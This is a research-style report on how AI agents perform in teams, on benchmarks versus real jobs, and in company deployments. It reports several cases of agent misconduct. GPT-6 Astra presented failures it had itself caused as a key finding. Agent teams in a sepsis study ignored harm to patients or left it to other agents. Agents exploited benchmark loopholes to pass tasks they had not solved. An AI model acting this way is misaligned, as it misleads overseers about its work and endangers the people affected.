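- In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a planner, an executor and a critic scored 1.5 points above a single agent that made the same number of model calls, well within chance. With two to three times the computing power, the team only tied.
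- In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol found equally cheap plans alone and in a team for five power systems. For three others, the team's plans cost slightly more.
- In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same in a team as alone, because the lead agent almost never delegated anything.

Earlier studies that favored teams of agents often compared them with one attempt by a single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also sample several answers. In one of the audited studies, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A majority vote on the agents' five pre-debate answers scored 74.7%, so the debate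 lowered the score.

Independent attempts have a better record when a test can pick the best one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), several teams of agents running a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, each attempted the whole task, and only the best result counted. For the same total price, they beat five attempts by the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. Sol's scores varied little between runs, so extra attempts helped it little, while the small model's best result kept improving.

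Splitting a budget into separate attempts can also end useful work too early. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs on tasks in speeding up AI software. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all six with GPT-6 Astra. Short runs did better on three tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, so the choice between one long run and several short ones depends on the model as well as the task.

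### When no agent checks the whole job

A team can fail even if every agent does its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single Claude agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the program among eight coders.

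The instructions set two conflicting goals. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

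The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

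Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a model to check the trajectories for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, and more often ignored the harm, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, partly because the model checking the trajectories had access to each run's outcome. The link was also weaker in the recommender task.

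The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole program and make one coder responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file. Naming a safety lead without the specification also helped, though less consistently. Group chat and having coders review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions focused on safety. In the sepsis task, telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either.

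The experiments used only Claude models, and the missed cases came with lower treatment costs, so the results don't show that teams do worse work in general. But they do suggest giving one agent in an invoice team the job of checking that the order, the record and the email agree, and the authority to correct them.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors but also rejects 10% of correct invoices, and a clerk correctly redoes every rejected invoice. The table shows the results for 1,000 invoices.

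| Worker's accuracy | Errors without the reviewer | Errors with the reviewer | Good jobs rejected | All rejections | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 80 | 60 | 380 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 95 | 135 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 10 | 2 | 99 | 107 | 13.4 |

The last column shows the total number of rejections per error caught. Leaving aside the cost of running the reviewer, it saves money only if an uncaught error costs more than that many rejections. If an uncaught error takes an hour to sort out and a rejection takes the clerk five minutes, one uncaught error takes as much time as 12 rejections. With a 95% accurate worker, the reviewer saves 40 hours of repairs and uses about 11 hours of the clerk's time. With a 99% accurate worker, it saves 8 hours and uses about 9.

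The result can be worse if rejected work goes back to the agent that produced it. Let p be the worker's accuracy, a the share of wrong work that the review process puts right, and b the share of right work that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

so the process helps only when p is below a / (a + b). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same threshold for agents that discuss their answers.

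If the worker repairs half of the errors the reviewer catches and spoils half of the good work it rejects, a is 0.4, b is 0.05 and the threshold is about 89%. The reviewer would raise one worker's accuracy from 60% to 73%, but lower another's from 95% to about 92%. A harness could reduce the damage by requiring the reviewer to identify a failed test or a mismatched figure before rejecting work. If that halved the wrong rejections without letting more errors through, the threshold would rise to 94%.

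## Why do high benchmark scores not carry over to whole jobs?

Benchmark tasks come with tests, so a reviewer can point to the ones an agent fails, and the best agents now pass nearly all of them. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 638 of 642 software tasks (99.4%) on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Results on ordinary work are much worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at Epoch AI normally do themselves, and no model met the standard for an employee on any of them.

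### Epoch tries to automate its own staff

The test grew out of a trial in February 2026, when the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own work to AI agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method of picking tasks that people do regularly, judging how well an AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the AI failed all of Ho's tasks.

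By October, Epoch had a larger set of 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks cover five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

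Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. The score is the share of rubric items the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the work is two-thirds finished, because the models may have met the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report could still earn credit for a sensible question and working code, even though the main conclusion was wrong. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

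In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, which is lower than the level it expects of an employee. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a second model reviewing the work might not have caught these problems.

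Open models also did worse in the October results than their benchmark scores would suggest. Mantell and Stewart report that these models struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks, yet the open model Kimi K3 scored 97.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, about level with GPT-6 Astra's 96.9%.

### What a benchmark task leaves out

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier models instead of people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The preference for easy grading has the most influence on which tasks benchmarks include. A program can mark an answer only if someone has already decided what counts as correct, and much of an employee's work is deciding that.

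| Part of a job | In a typical benchmark task | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | The request is complete enough to test | The clerk may want a refund, a corrected invoice or ten more boxes |
| Finding missing context | The material is in the test environment | A buyer agreed to a change by phone |
| Meeting unstated standards | The tests should check only what the request states | The company warns the buyer before it disputes a bill |
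| Getting access to systems | The tools work and the agent is logged in | Someone has to create an account and set its permissions |
| Leaving work that others can maintain | Nobody uses the result after grading | An auditor reads the note a year later |

A model that can query any database may have no way of learning about the phone call in the second row. Even benchmarks built around paid work leave out much of this. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

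Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes an example of the first problem in the table. The benchmark consists of 50 simulated tax environments containing 1,789 files in total, with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. One client, Anna, moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A seller can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, usually only after living in the property for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly replied that either date would satisfy this rule, but it did not tell Anna that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

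The agent answered the question correctly and would have passed a test that checked only the two dates. A tax adviser would probably have mentioned the deadline without being asked. An invoice agent could likewise handle invoice 4471 perfectly and never mention that Harrow Paper had also overcharged the company on its last three orders.

Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* describes APEX-SWE, a software benchmark that tests building systems separately from diagnosing failures in systems already in use. Models do better when they have a clear objective and a well-defined starting point, and are less consistent when the evidence is incomplete and they have to find the cause of a failure themselves. Mercor sells data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but the pattern matches Epoch's results.

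### Writing down what the tests had assumed

SWE-Bench Pro originally had some of the vagueness of real work, by accident. Each of its 731 public tasks combined a written instruction with hidden tests, and the two often didn't match. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty verifier or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
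| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | Reasonable work fails |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task becomes too easy |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Work that follows the instruction fails |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Many repairs only narrowed the set of tests that ran or added a missing detail, so the 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the old scores were wrong. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

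One of the 141 tasks with unstated requirements was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required it to use the folder name without the ending, so `Sample.app` became `Sample`. The instruction didn't mention removing the ending, and said to preserve names exactly as returned. Some agents reasonably kept `Sample.app` and failed. After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done.

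Finding these gaps took a lot of expert labour. In the first audit, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and reference solutions, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. In the second, the researchers ran four agent setups on every task and used a model to classify each failure as the fault of the agent or the task. The two audits flagged 200 tasks. The second found 39 that the first had missed, because an unfair test can go unnoticed until a strong agent submits sensible work and fails. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, about two hours per task.

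The engineers never changed a test to match an instruction. If a test checked behaviour that the instruction left out, they added that behaviour to the instruction without saying how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote code from the new instruction. The researchers kept the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests. They also closed loopholes that had let agents pass without solving the task.

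This made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed one of the hardest parts of a job, which is finding the missing requirements. The 99.4% score measures how well an agent does after experts have found them and written them down. In a company, the person making the request often doesn't know what they have left out until they see the result. An experienced colleague might guess that users want `Sample`, or ask about it.

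The original benchmark tested that judgment no better. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depended on arbitrary coding choices in the reference solution, which even an experienced programmer would have no way to know. A good test of judgment would omit from its instructions requirements that a competent employee could discover, and give the agent someone to ask.

Other benchmarks have similar defects. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, cites audits that found incomplete verifiers, contaminated data and missing statistical tests in widely used agent benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had rated four more benchmarks, one as verified and three as flawed. Epoch lacked enough published information to rate another four. A score can therefore be too low because the tests reject good work, or too high because they accept bad work.

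### Would a client or a colleague accept the result?

Tests that miss part of a change allow the second kind of error. In one discarded task, the agent had to add a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Code that passes its tests is not always good enough to use. In 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from real open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to merge into the projects. Common faults included missing documentation, thin test coverage and poor code quality. METR estimated that a patch that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work.

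In 2026 METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches by several models. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the exact share may be out of date, but the tests missed faults that matter to future maintainers of the code.

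The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

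A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' October post cites the index's breakdown of those early failures. About 46% involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. A harness that opens every file and checks that nothing is missing before delivery can reduce the file failures, but it wouldn't improve a poor animation.

In a later update covering Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the Center for AI Safety reports that the newest models automate substantially more projects than their predecessors. The 2.5% figure that people still quote is therefore a poor guide to current agents.

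Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional workflows, aims to cover many occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise it and a similar benchmark, GDPval, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations. They argue that the most expensive models will matter most in a few fields, such as chip design and biology, so tests of those models should concentrate there. That is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models, but the broader selection is more useful for judging how much ordinary work agents can do, since most of that work is outside those few fields.

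### Harnesses, context and strict graders

A low score on realistic work could also come from a poor test setup. The harness is an obvious possible cause, since some models' scores change a lot when it changes. Even the way requests are sent to the model can matter. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on τ-bench that the developer MiniMax reported between two ways of doing this with the same model.

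Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as fixing billing, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the best score, 38.8%. The same model in Claude Code scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Since both scores come from the same model and harness product, a generic harness can't explain the 60-point gap.

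Several other things might explain the gap. An agent working on private code has to learn the company's conventions, while a model may remember public projects, and even their fixes, from training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions can't prevent such recall. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so the result could change a good deal with a different ten. Its tasks may also be harder. Steunebrink recommends that benchmark designers choose tasks near the limit of what current models can do. A low score on such a benchmark partly reflects the choice of tasks and doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can handle.

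Lack of context is a weaker explanation for Epoch's results, because the models received roughly what a new employee would. But a new employee can also ask questions and revise a draft after comments, which these models could not do. One comment from a designer might have been enough to fix the crowded chart. Giving the models a second round with a fixed amount of feedback would show how many failures come from missing information and how many from an inability to use it.

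Under Epoch's grading, work either meets the full standard or fails, but failed work can still save time. Suppose a report takes an employee eight hours. If checking the agent's draft takes two hours and correcting it takes three, the agent saves three hours even though its draft didn't meet the standard. If the employee has to check every figure against its source and redo the analysis, the agent may save no time.

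The finding that no model passed any task also depends partly on which tasks remain in the set. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look difficult, and the removed tasks will be a better record of progress than the pass rate.

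Scores on realistic tests are rising quickly. Epoch's best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although with so few tasks, some of that rise could be chance. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. An agent that can use ordinary program windows needs engineers to build fewer connections to other systems, though it still needs permission to use those systems.

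As an agent's average score rises, its work may become acceptable quite suddenly. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and the agent has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per item, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real items aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so an item that requires judgment could keep the work from being acceptable long after the rest are easy. Until the agent reliably meets every item, a person has to read the whole result, because the score doesn't show which items the agent got wrong.

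## What do organisations still do by hand to run agents in production?

Most companies with agents in daily use still have people check the work. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the survey responses, 86 were about agents in production or in a pilot with real users. Every question was optional, so each figure below is based on fewer than 86 answers.

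Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. The invoice agent also takes fewer than five, making three tool calls before it needs the clerk's approval for the email.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed fix the order of steps in advance and leave the agent some freedom within each one. For example, one agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox with automated tests.

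Of the 31 respondents who described how they check results, 74% have people check them, 52% use a language model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules. Many teams use more than one method. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. All the interviewed teams that use a model as a judge also have people review its decisions. In two of them, the judge rates its confidence in each answer, experts review the low-confidence ones, and people also read a random sample of the rest.

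Random samples can miss errors entirely. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a month, the judge sends 150 of them to the clerk, and the clerk also reads a random 5% of the other 850. If 2% of those 850 are wrong, the clerk's sample of 43 will contain no errors in about two months out of five. If an update doubles the error rate, the sample will still contain no errors in about one month out of six.

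Pan and colleagues studied agents that had already reached users, so their study can't show whether short runs and human checks made these agents succeed. Failed agents may have had them too. The researchers also found many of their participants through their own professional networks, and the study predates the 2026 models. The paper presents its findings as evidence of how engineers approach the problem, not as a fixed estimate of how common each practice is.

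### Work before the first run

Much of the preparation for running agents has little to do with AI. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) found that agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and shops often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing separate systems before it launched an agent to answer fans. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of teams, systems and interfaces that its staff had maintained for years.

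For the invoice agent, this work might mean merging three entries for Harrow Paper in the supplier list. If the agent finds only one, it may miss the order it needs and dispute a correct bill. A better model can't fix that unless it can find out that the entries belong to the same company.

People also have to write the instructions that tell agents how to do the work. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, the experts who review support tickets write the prompts for agents that handle simple customer problems. Engineers then review the prompts and supply the tools and automatic checks, and data scientists run the evaluations. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% of respondents wrote their prompts by hand, with or without a model's help, while 9% used automatic prompt optimisers. The teams interviewed preferred methods they could understand and change quickly, which may explain why the automated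 searches described earlier are still rare in production.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no test set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Of the other five, one built a test set from scratch with answers written by experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Two teams reported spending months collecting and labelling data. A common approach was to begin with a small set of questions with agreed answers and have experts add to it as real requests came in. The company with the invoice agent could build its test set this way, adding every invoice on which the clerk overrules the agent.

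Setting permissions takes judgment as well as technical work. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports, but it can't change the live system. Another team gives its agent the same access as the employee using it. The agent then can't open files the employee couldn't, but it may still have far more access than it needs. A clerk may be allowed to delete invoices, change suppliers' bank details and approve payments, and the invoice agent needs none of these permissions. If it runs under the clerk's login and misreads a request to "clear" the disputed invoices, it could delete them. A safer version of `update_record` would change only the status and the note.

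Shared logins make such mistakes harder to trace. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in another survey that agents shared credentials at 22 of 37 companies that enforce agent permissions. When two agents use one login, the accounting system can't record which one changed an invoice, and each has all the access the other needs.

### Credit memos at DBS

The Singapore bank DBS uses agents to draft credit memos, the documents its staff use to request approval for a loan. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times that as many as 70 agents read company accounts, industry reports and other material to produce a draft. A credit manager then reviews the draft and makes the final decision. DBS keeps a registry that identifies every agent, and it monitors and evaluates what they do.

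The number of agents DBS uses is uncertain. Lorica describes chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents, but finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* cites an August 2026 statement in which the bank described agents that perform more than 70 different tasks. A handful of agents could do that, and information could be lost at fewer handoffs.

DBS tested the system with 150 employees before extending it to about 1,500. The bank says credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that by at least 30%. A 30% cut would save up to 12% of a manager's time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. This is a goal rather than a measured result, and the net saving also depends on how long managers spend correcting the drafts. Tan did not give an error rate. She mentioned an earlier project, begun in 2014, that used IBM's Watson to generate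 wealth management advice. It reached only about 80% accuracy and did not succeed.

### Grid studies at Duke Energy

Duke Energy, a large US electricity company, uses agents in the studies it does before connecting something new to the grid. The agents run engineering simulations in parallel and check the results against regulatory standards. Howard Gefen, who manages the energy business at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Latitude Media that the whole process now takes hours instead of months. AWS built the tool with Duke and sells the computing service it runs on, so it has an interest in the result.

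It's also unclear how much of the time saved comes from the agents. Running simulations in parallel in the cloud would be faster even if an ordinary program started them. Gefen said a different set of Duke's simulations, used to forecast demand, took up to six weeks on the company's own machines before Duke moved them to the cloud. By then, Duke had been working with AWS for more than three years.

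Duke's engineers still review the results and make the decisions, according to Lorica. Duke's own session summary for the DISTRIBUTECH industry conference, *Revolutionizing our Grid Modernization Journey*, is less specific. It describes AI as enabling engineers rather than replacing them.

These successes are self-reported, like most of the examples Lorica collected, and Lorica advises some scepticism about the numbers. The examples are better evidence of how companies divide the work than of how much they save. Both DBS and Duke have agents do much of the gathering and calculating, and leave the decision to a person who would have made it anyway.

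Lyft's agents must pass fraud and safety cases to people, but the company doesn't script every step they take, because fixed steps would fail on problems nobody anticipated. Engineers can therefore limit what an agent may do without prescribing how it reasons.

### Who approves an agent's changes?

VentureBeat asked companies in July and August 2026 whether they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks but without a person's approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share allowing this fell sharply in one month. The table covers only respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents.

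| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or plan to within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people who make the final decision on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% combines 32% who already allow such changes, but only for certain low-risk agents, and 24% who are still building towards it.

August's 56% is based on about 118 respondents, because 16% of the 140 surveyed deployed no autonomous agents. Neither month's sample was random, since both consisted of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. If August's sample had been random, its margin of error would be about 9 points, and if July's had been similar, a 19-point fall would be roughly three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Final decision-makers also rose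 from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. Plumb points out that the fall also appears within that group, so its larger share can't explain the whole fall.

The comparison looks doubtful because the same survey shows the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rising from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. An earlier report, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. The closest August figure, which counts all 140 respondents, is 47%. The surveys show that many companies want people to keep approving changes, but they are weak evidence that companies across the economy suddenly changed their minds.

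Companies have reason to be careful, because passing internal tests often isn't enough. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or another language-model feature passed those tests and then failed in front of a customer. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, since a company with one bad release in 500 counts the same as a company with one in two. When Plumb's respondents chose the area of reliability spending that would grow most, 30% picked human review and 21% picked automated evaluation.

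### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The widely repeated statistic that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues. Pan and colleagues describe it as a study of economic viability from the viewpoint of business executives, and cite its findings as preliminary. An executive may reasonably call a pilot a failure because it hasn't saved money, even if the agent did its tasks correctly, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how often agents break.

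A reported failure rate depends on what the writer counts as a start and as a success. Suppose 100 companies consider using an agent, 40 run a pilot, 12 put the agent into daily use, and 5 can measure a saving. A headline could then give the failure rate as 70% (pilots that never reach daily use), 88% (pilots that produce no measured saving) or 95% (companies with no measured saving).

A figure with a clearer origin comes from Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, which found that 88% of its own AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment, Lorica reports. This is one company's count, and many proofs of concept should end there, because they are a cheap way to find out whether an idea deserves more money. But Wood Mackenzie responded by building a shared platform for developing and running agents, which suggests that some ended because each team had to create everything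 for itself.

Surveys by software vendors suggest that many agent projects have reached production but that organisations still have trouble running them. In Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), 50% of agent projects were in production for limited uses and another 23% were in mature use across the company. DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026) surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries, and 94% of organisations had operating problems after deploying agents. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), fewer than one team in three was satisfied with its tools for monitoring and evaluation. All three companies sell products for these problems, so they benefit when the problems look common.

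### The same model in a worse product

Deployed agents can get worse even if nobody changes the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API, which other companies use to call the model directly, was unaffected.

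| Change | Active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default reasoning setting | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had acted |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change to shorten waits, which had been so long for some users that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had reduced quality only slightly. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher setting after users complained.

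The second change was meant to save money. After an hour without activity, a conversation has dropped out of the provider's cache, so the next request is charged at full price. Anthropic planned to delete the model's old reasoning once at that point, but a bug repeated the deletion with each later request. The model became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the text the cache had to match, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

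Anthropic's engineers reviewed this code several times, by hand and with automated tools, and it passed all their tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. After the complaints began, the company took more than a week to find the cause. Later it gave the faulty code to its own review tool. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

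The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no problem. When the engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

A drop that small is very hard for an ordinary company to detect. If 3% means three percentage points, and rerunning the tasks changes 13% of outcomes, a company would need about 1,100 test tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. If reruns changed only 4% of outcomes, it would still need about 350. Testing on 100 past invoices could reveal a broken tool or a serious bug, but not a slightly worse prompt.

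A company can also monitor how an agent behaves, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to each task. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that, over time, Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in the audit. The company with the invoice agent could count how often the agent looks up the order before it disputes a bill. A sudden fall would be a reason to check the agent's decisions, though it wouldn't prove that they had become worse.

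Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. Its customers can't rely on those measures alone, because Anthropic doesn't test Claude Code on their own work, such as their invoices. Keeping the same model version wouldn't have protected them from any of the three changes.

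Model updates need the same care. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, harnesses and tests become fitted to a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working agent. For this reason, one team kept old models running beside new ones. Teams that had fine-tuned a model also had to repeat the training for each new version.

### Do organisations or engineers set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than capability will. Tottenham's two years of work on its records fit that view, since a stronger model released halfway through would not have completed that work. VentureBeat's respondents also became less willing to drop human approval during a year in which models improved rapidly, though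 the survey can't show why.

People who build agents give a more technical account. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Builders notice the problems they have to solve themselves, and lawyers or finance directors would probably rank these differently. Technical and compliance problems also overlap. In the interviews, five teams had to limit what their agent could do, or where they used it, because older systems had security and compliance requirements.

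Human approval shows how the two causes mix. The company needs the clerk to approve the invoice agent's emails because the agent is sometimes wrong, but the resulting delay looks organisational. If the clerk approves 500 emails in a row without changing anything, the true rate of bad emails is probably below 0.6%, and approval may have become the bottleneck. Or the clerk may have stopped reading them. The company could check by occasionally adding an email with a deliberate mistake and blocking it from being sent, whatever the clerk decides.

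Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as something that can change. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how trials could become faster. A company can ask the same about its approvals, and might require them only for new suppliers and large sums.

They also report a limit in the agents themselves, a growing gap between performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Pan and colleagues found a related divide in production. Teams with coding agents can compile and test a program within minutes, while the team whose agent prepares insurance requests may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. Reorganising the insurance team wouldn't bring that feedback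 much sooner, so its staff will probably have to check the agent's work for longer.
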